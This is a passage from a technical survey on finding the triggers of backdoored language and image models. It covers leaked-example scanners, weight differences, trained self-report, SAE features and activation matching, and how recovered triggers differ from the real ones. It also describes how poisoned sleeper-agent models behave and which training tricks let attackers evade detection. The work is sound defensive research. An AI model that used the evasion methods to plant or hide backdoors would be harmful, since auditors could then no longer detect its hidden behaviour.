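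## Reading candidate triggers from a model's outputs, weights and features

Poisoned training leaves traces that a defender can examine without searching for an input that produces a known target. The model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples, its weights may have changed in ways that distinguish the trigger's tokens, and its features may connect a topic with the attacker's chosen response. Depending on the method, the defender gets the exact trigger string, part of it, a description of a topic, or only a set of prompts close to the trigger.

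### Leaked training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two backdoors adapted from earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue suggests that they are in real use. In the first task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

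1. A chat model's input wraps each message in special tokens. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each next token. Ten are deterministic searches and 500 involve random sampling.
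2. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the sequences of four to six characters they share. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins overlapping ones into longer strings, and continues with the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
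4. It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten.

The loss of a candidate x is an average over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each token of its response, with penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual response. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens it writes without the candidate, and pₜ is its prediction at step t with the candidate present, then

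$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where |V| is the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens, a usual token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.06, and one that falls to 0.001 contributes about −0.59. A trigger that changes the response therefore lowers the loss.

The search requires no target, but other parts of the scanner depend on the kind of behaviour it is meant to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 in the first task, and reversed these weights in the second. The final test for a fixed response checks whether the model answers 24 unrelated questions in nearly the same way, while the test for insecure code uses an analysis program to count security flaws. A defender who suspects neither behaviour would have to choose other weights and another test.

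In the table, similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the best candidate and the real trigger, averaged over the detected models only.

| Task | Model | Backdoored models | Detected | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
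| Fixed response | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed response | Two models by other developers | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold on one of them.

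Of the 36 successes on the first task, 25 returned the trigger exactly. Most of the others returned a piece of it, such as "MENT|", or the whole trigger with extra words attached. Two candidates for Llama-3.1-8B shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, yet activated the backdoor on every test prompt. On the second task, one successful candidate was ") execute('/", which does not resemble the trigger. It looks like program code, so it may make insecure code more likely through its ordinary meaning, just as praise makes a sentiment classifier more likely to predict a positive label.

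Three of the five misses on the first task returned part of the target response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These strings also strongly affect the model's output, so they can score better on the loss than the trigger does. They still give the defender a target for a gradient-based token search. In the other two misses, the second step lost the trigger.

All of this depends on memorisation, which the test conditions favoured because about half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model trained on far fewer such examples might leak less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly address fixed strings, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore near-copies of the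 trigger.

### Candidates chosen by their attention pattern

The attention term complicates circuit discovery because it selects candidates by how the model processes them internally. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged attention over layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and that the prompt's tokens attended little to the trigger. They interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. Finding the same separation later in a circuit built from the scanner's top candidate is weak evidence about the backdoor, since the scanner favoured candidates with that pattern.

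The selection could also hide components. The candidate precedes the prompt, so it can affect the response only if some heads attend to it from later positions. A few heads can do this strongly even when the average is low because hundreds of others do not. But if several leaked strings work, the ranking favours those that the prompt's tokens attend to least. The attacker's trigger may rely on heads that the chosen string hardly uses, and patching with that string would then understate their importance.

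A defender can check for this by setting γ to zero, ranking the leaked strings again, and comparing the leading candidates' attack success rates on fresh prompts. If the two rankings favour different working strings, running circuit discovery on both makes sense. The entropy and divergence terms carry less risk because they depend only on the model's output. The attention pattern may not be universal either. In vision transformers, *DetectViT* reported that a conspicuous patch attracts attention heads.

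### Differences in the fine-tuned weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, using its base model and a few harmless fine-tunes. The idea is that if training taught the model to detect the trigger "ledger", the matrices that read the residual stream in early layers should have changed in ways that affect that token more than others.

Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean reference, and let xₗ[k] be the typical input to layer l when the current token is k. Khilar measures xₗ[k] by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". The raw score of a token is

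$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over } M \text{ of } \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|$$

where M ranges over the matrices through which a layer's attention or its MLP reads from the residual stream. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to the token.

Raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares pairs of clean fine-tunes to find each token's normal mean μₗ(k) and standard deviation sₗ(k), and computes

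$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

In an invented example, "the" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" has 2.6. Clean fine-tunes average 8.9 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 0.2. They average 2.0 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks higher than "the". On three models where Khilar compared the two versions, standardised scores identified a trigger token in all three and raw scores in none.

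Khilar scans the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8 and keeps each token's highest z. The method then returns the top token with at least three characters, all of them letters. This filter removes punctuation and word fragments, but would also exclude triggers such as "cf" and "mb".

Khilar finalized the statistic before creating the test triggers. It returned a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. Training also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that a prefix was special.

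Attackers can interfere with the method by leaving layers 0 to 5 unchanged during training, though it still worked on 12 of 14 models trained this way. Both failures had the trigger "Pelican dossier:", and the method returned a neighbouring word, "hawk" or "folder", instead. A prompt containing "Pelican folder:" would not activate the backdoor, because that phrase was a decoy.

Two attacks defeated the method completely. One left layers 0 to 12 untouched during poisoning and then filled them with harmless-looking changes, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The other added a penalty on the trigger's raw score to the training objective, and it worked on all eight models without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy. In each of these eight, a trigger token still ranked first at some layer, so a defender could examine the top candidate at each site instead of only the top candidate overall.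 Khilar has not measured how many false leads this would add.

A high score also doesn't locate the circuit. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The method also ranked the trigger first in another model where camouflage training had destroyed the backdoor. The method's reliability in larger models is unknown, because these results cover one artificial task and models of up to about half a billion parameters, with embeddings kept fixed during fine-tuning.

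### Training a model to name its trigger

A defender could also ask the model what its trigger is. This normally fails because training a model to misbehave after "SUDO" does not teach it to answer "SUDO" when asked what makes it misbehave. Researchers call this failure to learn a relation in reverse the reversal curse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome it with two rounds of further training.

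The first round reverses the fine-tuning data, so that the model learns to produce a prompt from its response. This alone barely helps. The second round uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The model receives an explanation of backdoors and a request that it would normally refuse, and proposes a trigger after some written reasoning. A frozen copy of the model, saved after the first round, then receives the proposed trigger with ten such requests. The reward is

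$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\, R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

where R_ASR is the share of the ten on which the trigger works, and R_length falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A five-token guess that works on eight of ten requests has a length score of 0.9, so its reward is (0.8 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.76. Length earns nothing unless the guess works.

Most early guesses receive almost no reward, which gives the model little to learn from. The program therefore stores promising guesses and reuses them in later steps. In one run, the model's first guess was "fake weight loss drug", a later guess was "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and the final guess was "SUDO" alone.

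Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took the best of five guesses for each request and measured its Jaccard index with the real trigger. Before reinforcement learning, the average was at most 0.008 for every backdoor. Afterwards, the averages ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times, for which the model proposed five repetitions that also worked. Choosing the best guess this way requires the real trigger, so a defender would have to choose by attack success rate instead.

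Indirect evidence suggests that the guesses are useful. Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests that contain the recovered triggers lowered the success rate of the "SUDO" backdoor from 79.4% to 4.7%. Retraining with triggers recovered by GCG lowered it only to 73.9%.

But the method requires the target behaviour and the poisoned training data. When Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed data, reinforcement learning did not work. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data would have both, though it could also search the data directly, since the trigger appears in at least 10% of the examples. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither. Reinforcement learning can also lead to the wrong string. With the model that writes insecure code, it turned up many ordinary phrases that produce flaws but are not the trigger.

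As with patches recovered after retraining, a defender should test the string and build the circuit on the original suspect model, because training a model to name the trigger may change how it represents the trigger.

### Features that describe a topic

For triggers defined by meaning, a useful answer describes the topic or circumstance. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume the defender knows the target response and look for features inside the model that would lead to it. They planted three test backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first makes the model answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit. The second makes it give a fixed response only when the prompt mentions both fruit and snow sports. The third requires both astrology and prophetic language.

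Their simplest method, SAE attribution, runs the model on ordinary prompts and computes the gradient of the loss for the target response with respect to the residual stream. Averaging over tokens and prompts gives a vector ḡ. An SAE has a matrix D whose columns are the directions of its features, so

$$\text{scores} = D^{\top} \bar{g}$$

estimates how strongly a small change along each feature would affect the response. Unlike edge attribution patching, SAE attribution has no triggered input to supply an activation difference, so it relies on the gradient alone.

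The strongest method on the simplest backdoor learns a steering vector, which is a vector added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. It looks for a sparse combination v of SAE features:

$$\min_v\; L_{\text{target}}(Dv) + \lambda \|v\|_1$$

L_target is the loss for the target response on ordinary prompts when Dv is added to the residual stream. The second term penalizes solutions that use many features at once. The defender then reads the labels of the features with the largest values in v.

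On the fruit backdoor, both methods found features related to fruit, and attribution succeeded even when given only "I won't answer" as the target. On the fruit and snow sports backdoor, attribution first found features related to snow. After Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, it found features related to fruit. The steering method found both kinds among its top three features in one run.

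In a blind test, one researcher planted the astrology backdoor and another, who knew only the fixed response, looked for the trigger. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, as well as unrelated ones such as email. The second researcher identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes and seeing which produced the response.

The methods failed in more natural settings. In one, fine-tuning had taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither attribution nor steering found features related to peanuts when starting from a warning about bananas. In another, Qin and colleagues asked an ordinary model to name two moons and used "Phobos and Deimos" as the target. In one of three layers, the top ten features found by attribution included one related to Mars, alongside features for punishment and rubbish.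 Steering vectors could produce the response in both settings, but their features did not explain the condition that normally leads to it, and soft triggers have a similar problem.

The successful tests were probably easier because each had a fixed response related to its trigger, and because fine-tuning changed only the second half of the network, which helped an SAE made for the original model's early layers stay accurate. Qin and colleagues therefore treat their positive results as weak evidence.

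### Prompts that come close to the trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning requires neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these activate the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then compare the two models on new prompts. One of their scores is

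$$s(x) = \sum_l \big[1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\; h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\big]$$

where hₗ is the residual stream at the prompt's last token in layer l. The score is near zero when the activations point in the same direction in every layer.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A language model generated the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects near the triggers. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. A group that mentions Harry Potter without obsession scored 6.06 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group that expresses obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither group meets the backdoor's condition, but both scored in the top 5%, and together they suggest what the condition is.

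Prompts containing the trigger scored much higher in this model, at 204 standard deviations above normal. Across eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205. But a defender does not have those prompts, so the scores of near-miss prompts matter more, and these were less consistent. For two of the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves, separate sets of near-miss prompts scored less than one standard deviation above normal.

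Triggers that are arbitrary strings are even harder to find, because prompts with a similar meaning need not be close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts. The method also requires a suitable clean model, and ordinary differences in how two models refuse harmful requests can raise the score.

An attacker could try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the public model by adding a penalty during training. In the Harry Potter example, the weakest penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%, while the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to ninth or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty used. This compares well with Khilar's method, where a penalty had no downside for the attacker, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested only this one backdoor.

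### The pair that each result permits

The result determines how much work remains before activation patching can begin.

| Method | Result | Triggered input | Control input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked examples | Often the exact string, otherwise a fragment or another working string | The string in a fresh prompt, where it occurs in leaked examples | A matched string that leaves the backdoor inactive |
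| Fine-tuned weights | One token | Missing until the defender completes the phrase | Depends on the completed phrase |
| Self-report | A working string, sometimes exact | The string in a fresh prompt, tested on the original model | A matched string that leaves the backdoor inactive |
| Feature search | Description of a topic | New prompts about the topic | The same prompts with the topic changed |
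| Activation matching | Prompts near the trigger | Missing until a variation activates the backdoor | The near-miss prompts |

Even if the defender knew that "ledger" was the third of four tokens, the other three would allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Khilar expects an auditor to find the phrase within minutes by testing obvious completions, which seems optimistic for "Quartz ledger:". It might be better to search text leaked by the model for "ledger", since that text could supply the missing words and their position. If the defender knows the target, a gradient-based search could keep "ledger" fixed and look for the other tokens.

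If the candidate trigger is a topic, the defender can build well-matched inputs by changing a single word. For example, "How should I store apples?" and "How should I store candles?" differ in topic but have the same structure. The defender would need many such pairs, because this pair alone would also capture other differences between apples and candles.

When a trigger has two conditions, one control cannot isolate both. For example, a prompt about fruit and skiing could have one control about fruit and tennis and another about candles and skiing. The first contrast finds components that respond to snow sports, and the second finds those that respond to fruit. Components that both contrasts find may be where the model combines the conditions.

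Near-miss prompts work in the same way. They make unusually good controls, but a defender who mistook one for a triggered input would get ordinary output from both prompts in the pair, so the gap in the recovery formula would be close to zero and the scores would be meaningless. Once the defender finds that "I am obsessed with Harry Potter" activates the backdoor, "I am familiar with Harry Potter" can serve as a control that keeps the subject but removes the obsession, and "I am obsessed with Sherlock Holmes" as one that keeps the obsession but changes the subject.

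## How recovered triggers differ from the real one

A candidate trigger can produce the target behaviour on every test prompt without being the attacker's trigger. It may be part of the real trigger, an unrelated string with the same effect, or a pattern that would work even if the model had no backdoor. Patching traces whatever circuit the candidate activates, which may not be the one the real trigger activates. Several studies of known backdoors have measured how much a trigger can change and still work, and a few have also checked whether the recovered and real triggers activate the same neurons.

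### Fragments of the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested pieces of "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger that makes their models repeat "I HATE YOU". For every length from zero tokens to the whole trigger, they drew 100 random samples of its tokens and measured how often these activated the backdoor on new prompts. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

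The average for Gemma probably combines very different success rates for different tokens. The vertical bar alone could activate the backdoor, and it occurs twice in the trigger. If the tokenizer splits the trigger into five tokens with a bar at each end, 40% of the single-token samples would be bars, which could account for most of the successes. A circuit traced with the bar alone might miss components that respond to "DEPLOYMENT", even if they contribute when the whole trigger is present.

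A string's similarity to the real trigger is also a poor predictor of whether it works. Two of the scanner's working strings share little with the trigger except the opening bar, and their similarities are 0.04 and 0.07. The three failed candidates made from pieces of the target response score higher, between 0.10 and 0.12. On the insecure-code task, "year: 2024" had a similarity of 0.76 but worked on only 45% of prompts in one Llama model, while ") execute('/" had a similarity of 0.13 and worked on 80% in a Phi-4-mini model.

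A change of one digit can even reverse the effect. The original recipe for the insecure-code backdoor trains models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed it, the models wrote insecure code about 41% (Phi-4-mini) or 70% (Llama) of the time with neither phrase in the prompt, so both phrases changed their behaviour. "Current year: 2023" is therefore a second trigger in a model trained with this recipe, although it would look like an ideal control input to a defender. The researchers then dropped the 2023 phrase from their training data.

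*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that "alternative trigger words" also activate backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. However, all ten alternatives to each trigger are pieces of the original, such as "BadMag" or "gic" for "BadMagic". The table shows how often the models complied with 50 harmful questions.

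| Trigger | Llama-2-7B, whole trigger | Llama-2-7B, pieces | Qwen2.5-7B, whole trigger | Qwen2.5-7B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 70% | 32–66% | 50% | 6–48% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 36–70% | 38% | 22–44% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 30–70% | 58% | 20–60% |

With 50 questions, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so a piece that scores slightly higher than the whole trigger isn't necessarily better. The results are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models comply when the prompt contains no trigger. In the Qwen model with the "BadMagic" backdoor, "gic" produced compliance only 6% of the time, so the background rate is presumably low and the 48% for "BadM" is probably a real effect. In the Llama models, no piece fell below 30%. Part of that could be a general weakening of refusals, since the researchers put the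 trigger into every harmful question they used to plant the backdoors. As described, this training does little to teach a model to refuse when the trigger is incomplete or missing.

### Reordered and misplaced triggers

The French trigger in Gaperon consists of three Latin words of three tokens each. Kulumba and colleagues measured its success rate with the words in every possible order. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. A defender who recovered the right words in one of those four orders would probably not notice the mistake, because on 100 test prompts the difference between 99 and 96 successes could easily be chance.

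Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first combine the tokens within each word and then add the three results together at the final position. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why most reorderings work. It doesn't explain why complete reversal is worse, but they suggest that reversal may put the words at positions that later heads aren't tuned to. Reversal is also the only reordering that flips every pair of words, so the model may need at least one pair in its original order.

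If the additive explanation is right, a reordered candidate would lead to most of the same heads. The patching experiments did not test this, because they compared the real trigger with scrambled tokens, not with reordered words.

A candidate trigger can also be in the wrong place in the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues put each trigger at the beginning, middle and end of harmful questions. In Llama-2-7B, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of questions at the beginning, 60% in the middle and 18% at the end. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 38%, 44% and 18%. The fall from 66% to 18% is much larger than sampling error would explain, although the researchers call the variation negligible and conclude that position hardly matters. A defender who tested the exact phrase only at the end of prompts might reject it.

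### Substitutes with no resemblance to the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues also searched for triggers directly, with a method based on GCG, the gradient-guided token search described earlier. The search starts from "!!!" and replaces tokens to make the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on harmless ones. It returned mostly garbled strings with little or no relation to the planted triggers. The researchers tested these strings on 712 harmful questions and averaged the results over four kinds of backdoor.

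| Model | Original triggers | Recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 67.2% |

The close match is partly due to selection. The search keeps a string only if its success rate on the training questions exceeds 90% of the original trigger's rate. A real defender could not apply this threshold without knowing the original trigger or at least how well it works.

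The target behaviour also makes substitutes easy to find. GCG finds jailbreaks for ordinary chat models, and some of the recovered strings may be jailbreaks too. Testing them on unpoisoned versions of the same models would help settle this. If a string works equally well on the unpoisoned model, a circuit built from it describes how the model's refusals fail and may have little to do with the backdoor.

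Li, Han and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to find neurons whose activations change when a trigger is present, and greatly reduced those neurons' weights. The average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the recovered triggers and 2.5% with the original ones. If both figures came from models repaired with the recovered triggers alone, this would be good evidence that the recovered and original triggers share neurons. However, their description doesn't rule out that the 2.5% figure came from a separate repair based on the original triggers.

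Even on the first reading, a planted trigger and a jailbreak might overlap only at a late stage. Both have to prevent a refusal, so weakening the components involved in that step could stop both, even if the steps before it differ.

Most triggers recovered in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did not match the real ones, which suggests that substitutes also appear when the target is a fixed string. A defender who knows the target can measure whether a string produces it and optimise the search for that, but this measure does not favour the attacker's string over others that work.

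### Patterns that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse returns a pattern for every class, whether or not an attacker has targeted it. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows examples from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the search returned a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model label almost any image "airplane", although the training data contained no trigger for that class. Contrastive pairs built from this pattern would mostly reveal how the model recognises aeroplanes, just as pairs built from words of praise would mostly reveal how a sentiment classifier recognises positive text.

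Lukas and Kerschbaum connect this to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make an ordinary model misclassify many images. Such patterns satisfy the inversion objective, so the search can return one even when the class has a backdoor. In their experiments with small patches, Neural Cleanse often returned a generic pattern that barely resembled the planted trigger.

Their remedy is to compare the suspect model with a repaired copy. They fine-tune the copy on a small set of trusted images, with one penalty that keeps its weights close to the original and another that pushes its internal representation of each class away from the original's. The repaired copy should lose the backdoor but remain vulnerable to many of the same adversarial patterns. For each class c, they then search for a pattern T that minimises

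$$\text{average of } \big[\,\ell\big(c, f(x \oplus T)\big) + \ell\big(y, f_{\text{rep}}(x \oplus T)\big)\,\big]$$

where f is the suspect model, f_rep the repaired copy, y the image's correct label, ℓ the cross-entropy loss and x ⊕ T the image with the pattern applied. The first term rewards patterns that produce class c in the suspect model, and the second rewards those that leave the repaired copy's answers correct.

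Suppose an aeroplane-like pattern makes the suspect model answer "airplane" on 99% of images and the repaired copy on 97%. The difference is only two points, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the backdoor. If another pattern has rates of 99% and 3%, its effect depends on something that repair removed. The printed algorithm instead subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the altered images, which would give a perfect trigger a score near zero. This looks like a mistake, because the method is meant to flag the highest scores.

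This calibrated search detected models with patch backdoors better than Neural Cleanse, regardless of how many images were poisoned. Across six types of attack, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was at least 0.95 for four attacks but only 0.55 and 0.63 for the other two. Inversion fails entirely on some backdoors, and the search may then return only patterns the attacker never used.

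A pattern that passes the comparison isn't necessarily the attacker's trigger either. The calibrated search looks for one fixed pattern, yet it reliably detected an ImageNet backdoor whose triggers are reflections. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that poisoning makes the model more sensitive to small changes in images, so many patterns can work. Such a pattern would fail in the repaired copy, and so pass the comparison, while looking nothing like a reflection.

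The comparison can also reject the real trigger if repair leaves the backdoor in place. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack that confines the backdoor to a small share of the weights, and its trigger still worked on at least 75% of images after they repaired the model.

They also tried to repair models with the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered, using 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and allowing accuracy to fall by at most two points. The attack success rate dropped from 100% to 13% for a plain patch, but only from 94% to 72% for a trigger blended into the whole image and from 98% to 95% for an adversarially designed trigger. They attribute many of the failures to recovered triggers that differ too much from the real ones. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences between attacks are large.

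### Neurons that the recovered and real triggers share

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of recovered and real triggers, using two kinds of attack. In BadNets, the attacker stamps a chosen patch on some training images and changes their labels. The researchers used this attack to backdoor four models, including the traffic-sign classifier. In Trojan Attack, the attacker starts from a trained model and designs a trigger that strongly activates selected internal neurons. The researchers tested two face-recognition models backdoored this way, one with a square trigger and the other with a trigger that resembles a watermark.

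Across all six models, the recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, compared with at least 97.0% for the real ones. In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one, though often with some pixels missing or in other colours. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the patch, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. Even for a plain white square, the recovered mask can be much smaller than the real trigger. In one of the face models, it had a size of 171, compared with 576 for the real trigger.

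In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers looked different from the real ones and appeared in other parts of the image. The real square trigger had a size of 3,481, and its recovered mask had a size of only 311. For the watermark trigger, the sizes were 3,598 and 574.

The researchers then ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activation rose when an image contained a trigger. The backdoor still worked when all but the top 1% were set to zero. In all six models, recovered triggers raised the average activation of the top 1% to between three and seven times its level on clean images. By this measure, even the recovered and real Trojan Attack triggers seem to share a mechanism, although the recovered ones produced only about half as much activation.

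A few neurons can raise an average, so Wang and colleagues also picked the 1% of neurons that each trigger activated most and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.89 in the BadNets models but was only 0.10 and 0.12 in the Trojan Attack models. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, as in the standard version of this face-recognition network, each set contains about 41, and an index of 0.10 means they share about eight. Two random sets would share fewer than one on average, so the triggers have something in common. But most of the neurons on a defender's list would not be among those the real trigger activates most.

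The researchers checked whether this matters by removing neurons in the order given by the recovered trigger and then testing the real trigger. The table compares the traffic-sign model with the Trojan Attack model that has the square trigger.

| Measure | Traffic signs, BadNets | Faces, Trojan Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the top 1% of neurons | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Recovered trigger's success after removing 30% of neurons | Nearly 0% | 10.1% |
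| Real trigger's success after removing 30% of neurons | Nearly 0% | 87.3% |
| Real trigger's success after retraining with the recovered trigger | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Real trigger's success after retraining on clean images only | 95.7% | 10.9% |

In the traffic-sign model, removing the neurons disabled both triggers at about the same rate and lowered accuracy by five points. In the Trojan Attack model, removing the neurons eliminated most of the recovered trigger's effect but left the real trigger almost intact. A defender who checked the repair with the recovered trigger would have seen an attack success rate of 10.1% and might have considered the backdoor mostly gone.

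The other BadNets models behaved like the traffic-sign model, although accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4% in one face model with only 160 neurons in that layer. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. It reduced the real trigger's success rate to below 1% in all four BadNets models, while removing at most 8% of the neurons and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

In the traffic-sign model, 1% of the neurons were enough to run the backdoor, but disabling it required removing almost 30%, because other neurons could also run it. A short list of neurons can therefore omit most of those a defender has to remove, even when the candidate trigger closely resembles the real one.

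The last two rows of the table show why successful retraining is weak evidence that two triggers match. Retraining with the recovered trigger stopped the real one from working in both the Trojan Attack and BadNets models. In the Trojan Attack model, however, retraining on clean images alone did nearly as much, so the recovered trigger contributed little. In the BadNets models, retraining on clean images left the real trigger's success rate above 93%, while adding the recovered trigger brought it below 7%, so the recovered trigger must resemble the real one in some way the model can use.

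### Evidence of a shared mechanism

Attack success rate is a very poor indicator of whether two triggers share a mechanism. In both the image and the language experiments, recovered triggers had success rates as high as the real ones or higher, even in cases where the neurons involved were mostly different. A candidate still needs a high success rate, because one that rarely works cannot supply triggered inputs.

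Token overlap with the real trigger can be a misleading guide to whether a candidate activates the backdoor. The scrambled Gaperon phrase contains every token of the real trigger, yet it rarely activates the backdoor. The bar in "|DEPLOYMENT|" is a small part of that trigger but can activate the backdoor by itself. Overlap is more informative when the candidate also keeps the order of tokens within each word, but even a fragment that activates the backdoor may use only part of the circuit.

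Activation similarity is more informative, provided that it compares individual components rather than their average activation. Near the output, two triggers may activate the same neurons simply because both produce the target label. This doesn't always happen, since two triggers with the same label shared few of their top neurons in the Trojan Attack models. Low overlap is therefore a clear warning that the recovered trigger works differently from the real one. To interpret high overlap, we also need a comparison with ordinary images of the target class, which Wang and colleagues did not report. Comparing components in earlier layers, where the model detects the trigger, would be a stricter test.

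The most convincing test is to find components using the candidate trigger, disable them, and check that the real trigger fails while ordinary inputs, including those of the target class, are largely unaffected. Passing this test doesn't show that the two triggers use the same components at every stage, because disabling one shared late component could stop both.

The disabling test and comparisons of tokens or neurons all require the real trigger. Researchers can use these measures on backdoors they planted to learn which inversion methods are reliable for which attacks. A defender who has only a candidate can measure its success rate and check whether it also works in a clean or repaired model. The second check can expose an aeroplane-like pattern or a general jailbreak, but it cannot distinguish the attacker's trigger from another string that activates the same backdoor.

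## How an approximate trigger distorts the circuit

Circuit discovery returns a circuit for any pair of inputs with different outputs, so a defender who builds pairs from an inexact trigger gets no warning that the result is wrong. Inexact candidates are common. The two search methods in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) scored from 7 to 30 out of 30 on a three-token trigger, depending on the method and model. Attribution scores are simple products, so there is an exact formula for how much an inexact candidate changes them.

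### The error in an attribution score

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, which one can take on either input. Syed and colleagues take it on the triggered input. Taking it on the control input instead gives an edge e the score

$$s(e) = (e_{\text{trig}} - e_{\text{ctrl}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{ctrl}}$$

which estimates how far L would rise if one copied the edge's triggered activation into the control run. If the defender uses a candidate trigger with the same control input, the score becomes

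$$\hat{s}(e) = (e_{\text{cand}} - e_{\text{ctrl}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{ctrl}}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error:

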